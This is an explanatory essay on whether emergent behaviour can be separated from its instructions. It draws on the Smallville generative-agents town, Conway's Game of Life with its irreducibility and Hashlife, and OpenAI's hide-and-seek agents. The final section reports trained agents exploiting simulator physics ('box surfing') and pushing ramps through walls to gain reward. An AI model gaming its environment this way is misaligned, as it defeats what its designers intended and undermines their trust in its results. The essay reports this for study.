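# Whether emergent behaviour in AI systems can be separated from the instructions that produced it

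## What it would mean to separate a behaviour from its instructions

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts has alone and that no instruction states. Flocks of birds, patterns in ice and stock market trends are the usual examples. Computer systems provide many more, because a program can contain very many interacting components (cells on a grid, artificial neurons, whole AI agents) whose joint behaviour nobody wrote down. Philosophers and scientists disagree over whether such behaviour is anything new or only the consequence of the rules, and over what evidence could settle this for a particular system. Part of the difficulty is that "Can a behaviour be separated from its instructions?" can mean any of four questions, and their answers may differ.

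### The Valentine's Day party

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. The choices come from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow requests. All 25 agents ran on the same model, a version of ChatGPT.

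The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character. To one of them, Isabella Rodriguez of Hobbs Cafe, they also gave the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Then they let the town run for two days of game time. Isabella invited friends and customers as she ran into them, spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the cafe, and got her friend Maria to help. Maria invited Klaus, and he accepted. (Verbs like "invite" are shorthand, as the researchers warn in a footnote. Behind each is a piece of text from the model, which the code turns into speech or movement.)

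Only Isabella knew about the party at the start, but 13 of the 25 characters knew by the end. The researchers asked every character about it and checked each "yes" against that character's stored memories to find the conversation in which they had heard the news. Of the other twelve who knew, five came. Three cited conflicts, including a painter busy with an upcoming show, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. Over the same two days, the number of characters who knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight.

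| What the researchers wrote | What they say they left open |
|---|---|
| Isabella's intention to hold a party, with its date and hours | Whom she would invite, and whether the news would travel |
| Maria's crush on Klaus | Whether Maria would ask him to come |
| A paragraph on each character, including who knows whom | Which characters would turn up |

The emergent part was the route the news took and the guest list, since the idea of a party was already in the seed. In the abstract, the researchers mention only one seed, Isabella's wish to hold one, but in the body of the paper they add Maria's crush, which plausibly accounts for one of the guests.

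### What counts as an instruction

Nobody wrote the guest list into a prompt, the text that a language model receives when someone uses it. But prompts are only one of the things people specify. "Instructions" here means all of them:

- update rules, which fix how each component changes from one step to the next
- program code around the components, including the code that lets them interact
- a reward, which is a score that training pushes a system to increase
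- the training procedure and the training data
- prompts, including standing instructions that stay in place throughout
- configuration files, where an owner sets things like an agent's character and the tools it may use

In agents built on language models, the code around the model matters more than outsiders tend to assume. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of the agent's state.

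Smallville's harness stored everything a character perceived as a list of sentences. Before each decision, it scored these memories on how recently the character had used them, how important the model had rated them on a scale of 1 to 10, and how closely they matched the present situation. It put the best-scoring memories into the prompt. This code doesn't mention parties, but it affected what characters knew about Isabella's party. When an interviewer asked the character Tom about it, the code retrieved his plan to discuss the election with her there, but not his memory of hearing that there was a party. Tom said he wasn't sure one was happening.

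The training is harder to see than the instructions and probably matters at least as much. The researchers didn't have to explain what a Valentine's Day party is, because the model had learned that from human writing. Sometimes the training also led to behaviour they did not want. One character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Some characters walked into an occupied one-person dorm bathroom, because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people.

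A behaviour can also come from a model default, which is what a model tends to do because of its training when the prompt does not ask for it. Park and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT's further training had made their characters too cooperative. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions for her party, even when they didn't suit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. This cooperativeness would help an invitation spread, but the researchers left comparisons between underlying models to future work, so nobody knows whether less cooperative characters would have held the party.

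These instructions also came from different groups. OpenAI trained the model, and the researchers wrote the harness, the biographies and the seeds. The claim that nobody told them to can therefore be true of one group's instructions and false, or at least doubtful, of the other's.

With that in view, the four questions are these:

1. Could someone deduce the behaviour from the instructions in principle?
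2. Could someone predict it without running the system?
3. Can an experimenter trace it to one instruction, by changing that instruction and comparing the results?
4. Can one describe and explain it at its own level, without going through the components one by one?

### Deduction in principle

For software the answer is yes, because repeating the same arithmetic with the same model parameters, harness, seeds and recorded random draws makes the same five guests arrive. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues this for neural networks in general. A single artificial neuron cannot do what the trained network does, just as a single brick gives no shelter, but the network's parameters and the rules for combining them fully determine its capacity to predict. Kim grants that randomness can make an exact repeat infeasible in practice.

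People have long resisted this kind of answer. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad described wholes whose properties nobody could deduce, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* presents his book as the most developed form of British Emergentism. Broad's example, which the preprint *Emergence's Collapse Problem* quotes, was common salt. He thought that someone who knew everything about sodium alone, chlorine alone and their other compounds still could not deduce the properties of salt.

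Whether a behaviour can be deduced from its parts depends on what counts as knowledge of the parts. Someone who knew everything about each Smallville character in isolation could not work out the guest list, because it depends on who bumped into whom. They could work it out if they also knew the rules by which the characters meet and talk. The statistician Shalizi (2025) makes this point in *Emergent Properties* against careless uses of the word "emergent". If "properties of the parts" excludes the relations between them, then the pressure of a gas is emergent, and reductionists have no reason to object. If it includes those relations, emergence would be a serious matter, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish a case, since they could report at most that nobody has managed the deduction so far.

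In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) gives the modern definition of strong emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent with respect to a lower-level domain when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths in that domain. If anything is strongly emergent from physics, the laws of physics must be supplemented with further fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He expects everything else, including chemistry and economics, to follow from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness.

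*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". It criticises Timothy O'Connor's version, in which a property of the whole acts directly on the behaviour of the parts, and this influence does not reduce to anything the parts do. Bedau allows that this is logically possible, but asks where such a power would come from, since by definition it cannot come from adding up the powers of the parts. He also objects that defenders of strong emergence kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, by then about twenty-five years old, and takes this as a sign that no working science needed the idea.

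This objection does not apply straightforwardly to Chalmers, who allows that consciousness might be a new quality with no causal power. Strong emergence also still has defenders. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) defends exactly two forms of emergence, a weak one compatible with physicalism (the view that everything is fundamentally physical) and a strong one that is not, and argues that some free will is strongly emergent. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, Wilson also denies that failures of deduction are distinctive of strong emergence. If that is right, Broad's test would be a poor way to detect strong emergence even if it exists.

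None of this supports the view that the Smallville guest list was more than a consequence of its instructions. Klaus's trip to the cafe can be explained without any new law of nature. And because the behaviour of every program is deducible, asking whether it is deducible can't distinguish interesting cases from dull ones.

### Prediction without running the system

The oldest statement about machines in this debate is Ada Lovelace's. In the 1840s, she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game, discussed a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise.

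Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully what to expect. He blamed the contrary view on the false assumption that once a mind has a fact, it immediately sees all the consequences, when working them out takes effort. He expected his critic to object that the surprise was a creative act on Turing's part and no credit to the machine. He answered only that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

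This does not fully answer Lovelace. She expected the Engine to produce numbers nobody had yet worked out, so she was hardly denying that its results could be new to people. Turing does show that saying the instructions determine a behaviour is different from saying we knew it would happen. The surprise reflects the limits of the person who wrote the instructions, who would have been less surprised if they were better at calculating.

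Turing's second argument was about machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing also explained how a machine's rules can change if they already describe everything it will ever do. The underlying rules stay fixed, and learning alters only humbler rules that hold temporarily. For a modern neural network, people write the training procedure, and the procedure produces the network's weights. Lovelace's phrase about what we "know how to order" fits the procedure but is a poor description of the weights.

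Turing also noticed that inferring instructions from behaviour can be just as hard as inferring behaviour from instructions. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. Turing, who knew the instructions completely, defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the response to an untried number.

Bedau defined weak emergence in terms of the difficulty of prediction. His definition concerns a system S made of small parts that change over time according to a rule D (the "microdynamic"). A large-scale state P of S, made up entirely of the states of the parts, is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but *only by simulation*, which means applying D step by step and observing the result. The external conditions are the system's starting state, anything that reaches it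 from outside, and chance events.

The restriction is about which derivations exist, not about human limits. Someone with unlimited calculating power would go through the steps faster than we do, but would still have to go through them. So weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle. Bedau says so, while admitting that some readers will not want to call it prediction if the only method is to watch the behaviour happen. Chalmers uses the same term more loosely, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are *unexpected* given the lower-level principles. On his definition, unlike Bedau's, a behaviour could stop being emergent once people get used to it. Bedau's definition has met objections of its own, which come up with Conway's Game of Life.

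How well the party could be predicted without running the simulation depends on how much detail one wants. It is easy to guess that an invitation from a friendly cafe worker would draw somebody, and Maria's crush on Klaus makes him a likely guest. It is harder to predict that the painter would stay away, or that the news would reach twelve others rather than six or twenty. Nobody has shown a way to get those details without running the simulation, or proved that there isn't one.

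### Tracing a behaviour to one instruction

The natural method is a counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one thing, such as a line in a prompt or the contact between agents, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. If the party doesn't happen without Isabella's seed, the seed was a cause.

The test can be applied even when no instruction mentions the behaviour. Chalmers borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that overloads at around 35 users. No designer wrote the number 35 into the system; it results from many decisions about other things. Searching the code for the line that sets the limit would therefore fail, but changing those decisions one at a time could still show which of them affect the limit.

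The test cannot generally show what percentage of a behaviour came from the prompt and what percentage from the interaction, because the behaviour may need both. A lamp wired to two switches in series lights only when both are closed, so neither switch accounts for a particular share of the light.

| Switch A | Switch B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 100 |
| open | closed | 0 |
| closed | open | 0 |
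| open | open | 0 |

When the lamp is lit, opening switch A removes all 100 units of light, and so does opening switch B. The two effects add up to 200 units, twice the light there was to explain, so the light can't be divided into a share for each switch. This is because what each switch does depends on the position of the other. Shares do make sense for two separate lamps giving 60 and 40 units, since switching off the first removes 60, switching off the second removes 40, and the sum equals the total light in the room.

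One can measure the dependence. Take the light with both switches closed, subtract the light with only A closed and the light with only B closed, and add back the light with neither. For the separate lamps this gives 100 − 60 − 40 + 0 = 0. For the single lamp it gives 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100, so all of the light belongs to the combination. (A related quantity for information, synergy, comes up with groups guessing a number.)

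Giving each switch 50 percent of the credit doesn't show whether the light needs both switches. Two separate lamps of 50 units each would get the same split, but opening one of their switches would leave half the light on. Shares of *variation* are legitimate, as long as one remembers that they describe how the switches are used in a particular house, not how the house is wired. If B is nearly always closed, A will account for nearly all the changes in the light, but in a house with the same wiring and other habits, B might.

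If the switches are instead wired side by side, so that either one is enough to complete the circuit, opening just A or just B changes nothing, and someone who tested them singly would conclude that neither matters. Smallville also had a case like this. Tom heard about Sam Moore's candidacy from Sam, and John heard about it from another source. The two men later discussed the election, so deleting just one of the earlier conversations might not have kept the news from either of them.

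The party seems to have depended mostly on causes that were each necessary. Without Isabella's intention there would have been nothing to announce, without the code for conversation no one would have heard about it, and without what the model learned from human text no one would have understood an invitation. We therefore can't say what percentage of the party came from the prompt, but we can ask whether these guests would have come without that line, everything else being equal. Enough such comparisons, including some that change two things at once, can show how the causes combine. Bedau has this dependence between causes in mind when he attributes the need for simulation to "non-additive interactions" among the parts.

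Park and colleagues did not run that experiment on the party. They switched off parts of the memory system only for interviews at the end, and 100 people ranked how believable the characters' answers were. They explained that re-running the town under each condition would have sent the simulations into different states, making comparison difficult. Whenever small differences grow, a run with a line of the instructions and a run without it will differ for reasons unrelated to that line. The experimenter therefore needs many runs of each, which is expensive when two days of Smallville cost thousands of dollars.

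### Explanation at its own level

If the deduction were possible and someone carried it out, the result would be an enormous record of arithmetic that ends with five characters at a cafe. The record would be correct, but it would not help anyone understand why the news spread.

The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" gave this idea its slogan. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who has those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. Physicists had the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before anyone explained it, because they first needed new concepts about large collections of particles. Anderson's claim is about explanation and is compatible with the view that such behaviour can be deduced from the laws, so people who quote the slogan as evidence for something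 stronger are misusing it.

Bedau finds the same independence in weak emergence. A simulation produces a lot of accidental detail, but the large-scale pattern may be simple and may hold across systems with different starting points and even different underlying rules. Shalizi, a self-described reductionist, offers a way to make this exact. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and can be predicted more efficiently, in a sense that information theory defines. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, since the motions of the molecules determine it completely, yet someone can use temperature and pressure to forecast how the gas will behave without tracking any molecules.

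By this standard, Smallville offers only a candidate description: "News spreads when someone who knows it meets someone who doesn't." This describes the town as a whole, and sociologists were using it long before language models existed. To meet the standard, it would have to predict something, such as how many characters will know the news after two days given how often they meet, and its predictions would have to hold with another model or another cast. The result of 13 out of 25 characters comes from a single run, so it is only one data point.

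## Conway's Game of Life: every rule is known

In Smallville, part of the instructions lay in a language model's training, which nobody can read line by line. Conway's Game of Life has no such hidden part. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner's columns in *Scientific American* made it famous from 1970 onwards. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same moment according to a fixed rule. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The update rule has two parts:

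- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

The rule and the starting pattern are the only instructions in Life, and nothing is random, so anyone with enough patience can deduce everything that happens. It is much less clear how much anyone can predict without working through the steps.

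Take four living cells in a row:

```
start          step 1         step 2
. . . . . .    . . # # . .    . . # # . .
. # # # # .    . . # # . .    . # . . # .
. . . . . .    . . # # . .    . . # # . .
```

In the first step, each end cell has only one living neighbour and dies. The two middle cells have two each and survive. The two dead cells directly above them and the two directly below touch three living cells each, so all four come alive. In the second step, the four corners of the new block have three living neighbours each and survive, but the two cells in its middle row have five each and die. The dead cells just left and right of that row touch three living cells each, so they come alive.

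The result is a ring of six cells that players call a beehive. Every living cell has two living neighbours, and no dead cell has exactly three, so the grid will never change again. After computing only two steps, we know what it will look like at step one million.

### Gliders, guns and the R-pentomino

The glider is a pattern of five living cells that cycles through four shapes. After four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along the diagonal. Cells don't move, they only switch on and off, but a glider in an empty grid travels in a straight line forever. Other patterns include glider guns, which emit a new glider at regular intervals, and eaters, which destroy gliders that run into them.

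Conway devised the rule but did not foresee all of this. Early simulations suggested that patterns which start finite stay finite. Gosper (1984) recounts in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* that this led Conway to conjecture that there were no "puffer trains", patterns that travel for ever and leave permanent debris. The paper includes an example of a puffer train, which disproves the conjecture.

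The R-pentomino also has just five cells, arranged a little like a letter r, and looks no harder than the row of four. But by step 100, according to Bedau, it has grown into five square blocks, a small oscillating pattern, a glider and some unstable clusters. By step 150 it has three blocks and two gliders. It settles only after 1,103 steps. The debris then fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells, excluding the gliders that have flown off.

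### Why no method works for every pattern

No method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, because Life patterns can work as computers.

A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. Guns and eaters can be arranged to process these signals as AND, OR and NOT gates, the basic parts of a digital circuit. Conway proved that such gates can form a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The program is part of the starting pattern, so the full instructions for a Life computer may be enormous even though the update rule fits in two sentences.

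The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs "it stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "it runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

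A builder can design a computer within Life that destroys itself when its program stops, leaving an empty grid. A general method for deciding whether a pattern dies out would therefore also decide whether a program stops, and no general method can do that. Bedau makes the same argument about whether a pattern ever stabilises.

This is a theorem, so it holds however clever or fast the predictor is. But it rules out only a single method that works for *every* pattern. Someone could still work out the fate of the row of four, or find separate methods for large families of patterns.

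### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability also applies only to questions about the unlimited future. Anyone can find out which cells will be alive at step 1,000 by running the pattern for 1,000 steps, though there might be no faster way. Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no computation can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. A question can therefore be decidable even when the process it concerns is irreducible.

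Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that Wolfram neither made "as many steps" precise nor formally proved the claim. One can make it precise by comparing how quickly different methods get the same result. Suppose a bacterium and all its descendants divide once in every generation and none of them dies. To find how many there are after 16 generations, one could:

- simulate every division, which takes 65,535 additions
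- double the number 16 times
- start from 2 and square four times, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536

The simulation is reducible, because the formula 2ⁿ gives the result without computing the generations in between. A process is irreducible if no method's running time grows more slowly than that of the process itself. Even then, another method could be faster over any particular finite stretch, because the comparison leaves out fixed overheads and applies only as problems become very large.

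Some researchers instead call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This definition relies on the unproven conjecture that some of those problems cannot be solved quickly (P ≠ NP).

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. According to Aaronson (2026), the running time of the model's method grows roughly like exp(n/√log(n)). This is still too slow to be practical for large puzzles. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP, which was still an open question in late 2026. The refutation therefore removed support for claims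 that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but not for claims that NP-hard predictions have no quick exact solution. The undecidability of Life does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or on whether P equals NP.

NP-hardness also concerns only exact answers. Finding the shortest round trip through many towns is NP-hard, but people routinely find good routes. One can similarly approximate a cellular automaton by merging neighbouring cells into larger ones and ignoring some of the detail. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who did this with automata that Wolfram considers irreducible and found that simple, predictable rules could describe the coarser version.

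Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Prediction comes in degrees, and irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction. If emergence requires only that perfect prediction be impossible, every natural phenomenon is emergent, because nobody predicts any real physical system perfectly. If emergence also requires that good approximate predictions be impossible, irreducibility does not establish it.

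The point about approximate prediction seems right. The claim that the stricter standard makes everything emergent is less convincing for software. People can predict beehives and lone gliders perfectly, so requiring perfect prediction still separates some Life patterns from others. Whether perfection matters depends on what one wants to know. One wrong cell can ruin the output of a Life computer but hardly affects an estimate of how many cells will be alive.

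### Derivable only by simulation

The R-pentomino's limited growth is one of Bedau's main examples of weak emergence, behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. It may well be weakly emergent, but nobody has proved it. Bedau writes only that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to let the pattern run. The undecidability theorem doesn't prove it either, since it concerns only methods that would have to work for every pattern.

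It is also hard to say exactly what "only by simulation" excludes. The following argument is a valid derivation that contains no simulation: if the starting pattern is an R-pentomino, growth is limited; the starting pattern is an R-pentomino; therefore growth is limited. One could reply that we know the first premise only because somebody ran the pattern, but then the definition depends on how people came to know something, whereas Bedau wanted it to depend only on which derivations exist. One could instead accept only derivations that use a general method, applicable to other starting patterns too, but then somebody has to decide how general the method must be.

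Simulation alone isn't enough either, because no finite run can show that a pattern will stay within bounds for ever. People run the R-pentomino to step 1,103, recognise the remaining objects as ones that stay still, repeat or fly away, and work out what happens after that by reasoning, as we did with the beehive.

Gosper established the behaviour of the puffer train in the same way. Its front part advanced five cells every ten steps and left a puff of debris, but the puffs interacted violently and might have destroyed it. The trail became regular only after some 2,000 steps, with a period seven times the original. This regularity proved that the pattern would continue indefinitely. Similar candidates had puffed for several hundred steps and then fallen apart. Gosper thought there was probably no way to settle such questions except by experiment.

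A defender of Bedau can reply that the reasoning became possible only after the run, so the simulation was still necessary. This is fair, but it changes the definition to "derivable only with *some* simulation" and leaves open how much is needed.

In 2008 Paul Hovda proposed treating emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much computation someone needs to derive the behaviour. The R-pentomino would count as far more emergent than the row of four, as it should. However, Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that Hovda admitted the amount of computation may depend on the formal language used to describe the system and on what one counts as a step.

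### Hashlife

Gosper's algorithm, now known as Hashlife, makes Hovda's difficulty concrete. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so for a while nothing outside a large square can affect its middle, and the algorithm can compute the middle's future from the square alone. An 8-by-8 square determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later, and a 256-by-256 square determines its central 128-by-128 square 64 steps later.

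The program divides the grid into squares, each made of four smaller squares, down to single cells. It stores squares with identical contents only once. When it works out the future of a square's centre, it stores that too, and looks it up whenever the same square appears again, at any place or time. It applies Conway's rule directly only to squares of 4 by 4 cells, and combines thirteen smaller results to get the future of each larger square. It can store an empty grid more than four billion cells wide as 33 squares.

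For repetitive patterns, the reduction in computation is enormous. In an article for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Tomas Rokicki ran a pattern called the breeder, whose population grows with the square of the number of steps, for one trillion steps. The program took less than a second to finish and print the exact population, 1,302,083,334,180,208,337,404.

Whether or not one calls this simulation, it takes fewer steps than the pattern itself, so the breeder is reducible. The breeder's score on a scale like Hovda's would depend heavily on whether one counted ordinary cell updates or Hashlife's operations. Counting only the operations of the fastest possible method would remove some of this arbitrariness, but there is no general way to find that method.

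Hashlife speeds up some patterns more than others. Gosper says that patterns must be "sufficiently repetitious" in both structure and behaviour to benefit. Even on suitable patterns, the program starts more slowly than a conventional one because it must first build up its store of results. The same rule therefore produces some patterns with enormous shortcuts and others for which nobody has found any.

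### Densities that an average gets wrong

Because the rule depends only on how many neighbours are alive, we might be able to use it to predict what fraction of the cells will be alive after a long time, without knowing their exact positions. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tested this on a 201 by 201 grid whose edges wrapped around. He used random starting patterns at densities from 0 to 100 percent, in increments of 1 percent, and ran each density 30 times for 5,000 steps.

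Nearly all starting densities between about 7 and 70 percent led to a final density of around 2.9 percent. Populations that started below about 3 percent tended to die out, as did almost all of those that started above about 80 percent.

Schmickl then tried to predict these numbers from the rule. Cells with four or more living neighbours die or stay dead, which lowers the density, while dead cells with three come alive, which raises it. The balance should lie between three and four living neighbours out of eight, so he predicted a density of 3.5/8, or 43.75 percent, which is about fifteen times the actual figure. By similar reasoning, populations should die out below 2/8, or 25 percent, but the actual threshold was about 3 percent.

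The same reasoning worked quite well for three close relatives of Life:

| Living neighbours needed for birth | For survival | Density predicted by Schmickl | Density in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Life) | 2 or 3 | 43.75% | about 2.9% |
| 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 56.25% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 31.25% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 56.25% | 48.0% |

The first two rows differ only in one part of the update rule. Allowing birth with four living neighbours raises the final density from about 3 percent to about 51 percent.

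The prediction fails for Life because an average treats living cells as evenly spread, but they gather into small objects separated by empty space. Each cell in a two-by-two block has three living neighbours and survives, even if the region around the block is almost empty. The arrangement of cells can matter more than their density. When Schmickl placed ten R-pentominoes on the grid, only 0.12 percent of the cells were alive. That is far below the density at which random populations die out, but the population grew to about 2.4 percent.

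A model from ecology did much better. If N is the number of living cells, its change per step is

R × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/C) × N

where A is the population below which numbers fall towards zero, C is the level at which they settle, and R sets the speed. With A = 1,000, C = 1,172 and R = 0.00075, this one equation reproduced the main behaviour across the whole range of starting densities. It is less impressive as a prediction, since Schmickl chose A and C to match what the simulations had already shown and then adjusted R to fit. But it does offer a simple description of the population that never refers to individual cells.

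Hashlife and the averaged model are both meant to avoid computing every cell at every step. Hashlife succeeds by reusing structure that the averaged model discards, which is why the averaged model fails. The ecological model also leaves out structure, but uses observations to account for how structure affects the population.

Schmickl suggests that the settled density may be strongly emergent, but concedes that he has no definitive proof. He calls a property strongly emergent if nobody can build a consistent model that leads from the small-scale rules to it. By Chalmers's stricter definition, the density clearly isn't strongly emergent, since Schmickl deduced it from Conway's rule every time he ran a simulation.

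Nor does the failure of a simple model show that better ones are impossible. Schmickl found no help in his rule-based model for explaining why populations that start at 70 percent do well while those that start at 80 percent nearly die out. A short calculation gets most of the way. If each cell starts alive with probability p, independently of the others, the expected fraction alive after one step is exactly

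84p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p⁴(1 − p)⁵

The first term combines births with survival on two neighbours, and the second covers survival on three. For starting densities of 70, 75 and 80 percent, the formula gives densities of 5.4, 2.6 and 1.0 percent after one generation. Overcrowding kills almost all the cells, and the densest starts leave less than the roughly 3 percent living cells that a random population needs.

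This explanation is only partial, because it takes the 3 percent figure from simulations and the surviving cells are no longer randomly placed. If we treat them as randomly placed and apply the formula repeatedly, the density settles at about 37 percent, so even this more careful average is far above the long-run density in simulations.

### Is a glider a real thing?

The update rule has no term for gliders, and the cells would behave the same way if nobody had named the pattern. A glider may therefore seem to be only a way of speaking about cells.

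Berenstain offers a reason to resist this in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. She argues that Bedau's definition is too broad, because a random mess of cells may also be derivable only by simulation, yet there is nothing in it to explain. She therefore also requires the large-scale state to be *algorithmically compressible*, which means that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

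She takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a pattern is real if it can be described more efficiently than by listing every element. Gliders easily meet this standard. A list of a glider's living cells over 400 steps has 2,000 entries. Its shape, starting position and direction, together with the rule "one cell diagonally every four steps", contain the same information. We can also use them to predict that after 4,000 steps in an empty grid, the glider will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal.

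Dennett thinks the amount of inaccuracy a description may contain depends on people's purposes, which would make the reality of gliders depend partly on us. To avoid this, Berenstain turns to the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. They require that a real pattern support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet, and that it add something to the patterns we already have. An object consisting of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower does not qualify, because we can learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the two separately.

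As Berenstain acknowledges, compressibility by itself is a low threshold, and any grid with more dead cells than living ones meets it. At a density of 3 percent, that includes almost everything Life produces. She does not discuss the further problem that a very messy state can have a very short description, such as "Start with an R-pentomino and run it for 700 steps." If such descriptions count, nearly everything that grows from a small starting pattern is compressible, including the messes that the condition was supposed to exclude.

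An empty patch of grid is even more compressible than a glider, but far less interesting. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two. It classes information processing as synergistic in gliders and redundant in blank patches. Synergistic means roughly that the cells do something together that they don't do separately.

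Prediction seems to matter more than compression. Someone who knows only a glider's phase, position and direction can forecast its path through empty space without tracking individual cells. The forecast is correct whatever the forecaster's interests are, so a glider is more than a convenient description. But this does not show that the glider has any causal power beyond that of its cells. Wilson makes this objection to Bedau, arguing that the presence of a large-scale pattern does not establish that the pattern is causally independent. Berenstain replies that there is an objective measure of compressibility, the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. This supports the claim that the pattern is not just in our heads, but it does not show whether the pattern can affect the cells.

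The path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, because it is easy to predict. But it usually takes simulation to find out whether a random starting pattern will produce a glider at all. Bedau shows two such patterns, one in which a glider had emerged by step 26 and another that still had none at step 115. He notes that most random patterns produce one quickly, and that by running enough of them one can measure how often this happens and so establish a law about gliders without deriving it from the rule.

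## Hide-and-seek: only the goal and the physics are written

Conway's rule specifies what every cell does next, whereas OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment did not specify what the agents should do. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of agents in a simulated physical world, rewarded one team for hiding and the other for finding it, and let them play several hundred million games.

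The arena had fixed walls, and boxes and ramps that agents could grab, move and lock in place. Each team had one to three agents. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. After that, hiders received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, and they received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

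These agents were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models. They started out knowing nothing about hiding, boxes or ramps, and at first acted more or less at random. Training gradually made the actions that led to higher reward more likely. It used self-play, meaning that an agent's opponents came out of the same training and improved alongside it.

### Six strategies

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
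|---|---|---|
| few | both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| about 25 million | hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls and lock it |
| about 100 million | seekers | Push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in |
| about 110 million | hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| about 380 million | seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
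| about 458 million | hiders | Lock every box before the seekers can move |

As each team improved, the other needed new skills to compete. Running away works against seekers that chase badly, but once they chase well, hiders need something that blocks the view. A seeker outside a closed shelter gains nothing by running faster, so ramps became useful. The hiders then had a reason to spend their preparation time on ramps. The researchers call this an autocurriculum because the two teams set each other increasingly hard problems without anyone designing the lessons.

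Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also gives the figure of 458 million games, reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the researchers suspected that nothing new would happen. The seekers started riding boxes after another 270 million games.

### Was box surfing in the rules all along?

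The simulated agents' movement action applied a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were on the floor. If an agent on top of a box grabbed the box and then moved, the box moved with it. The researchers called this "box surfing". A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling at it, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. That seems slightly off, because the simulator computed what the movement code specified, and the result was a bug only in comparison with the game the designers had in mind. The collection also reports that hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the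 arena, where no seeker could use it. The word "bug" fits this trick better, because walls are supposed to stop ramps.

The rules allowed surfing from the first game, in the sense that a person with a joystick could have steered a seeker onto a box and surfed. But the rules of chess also allow every game anyone will ever play, and we learn little about a particular opening from knowing that it is legal.

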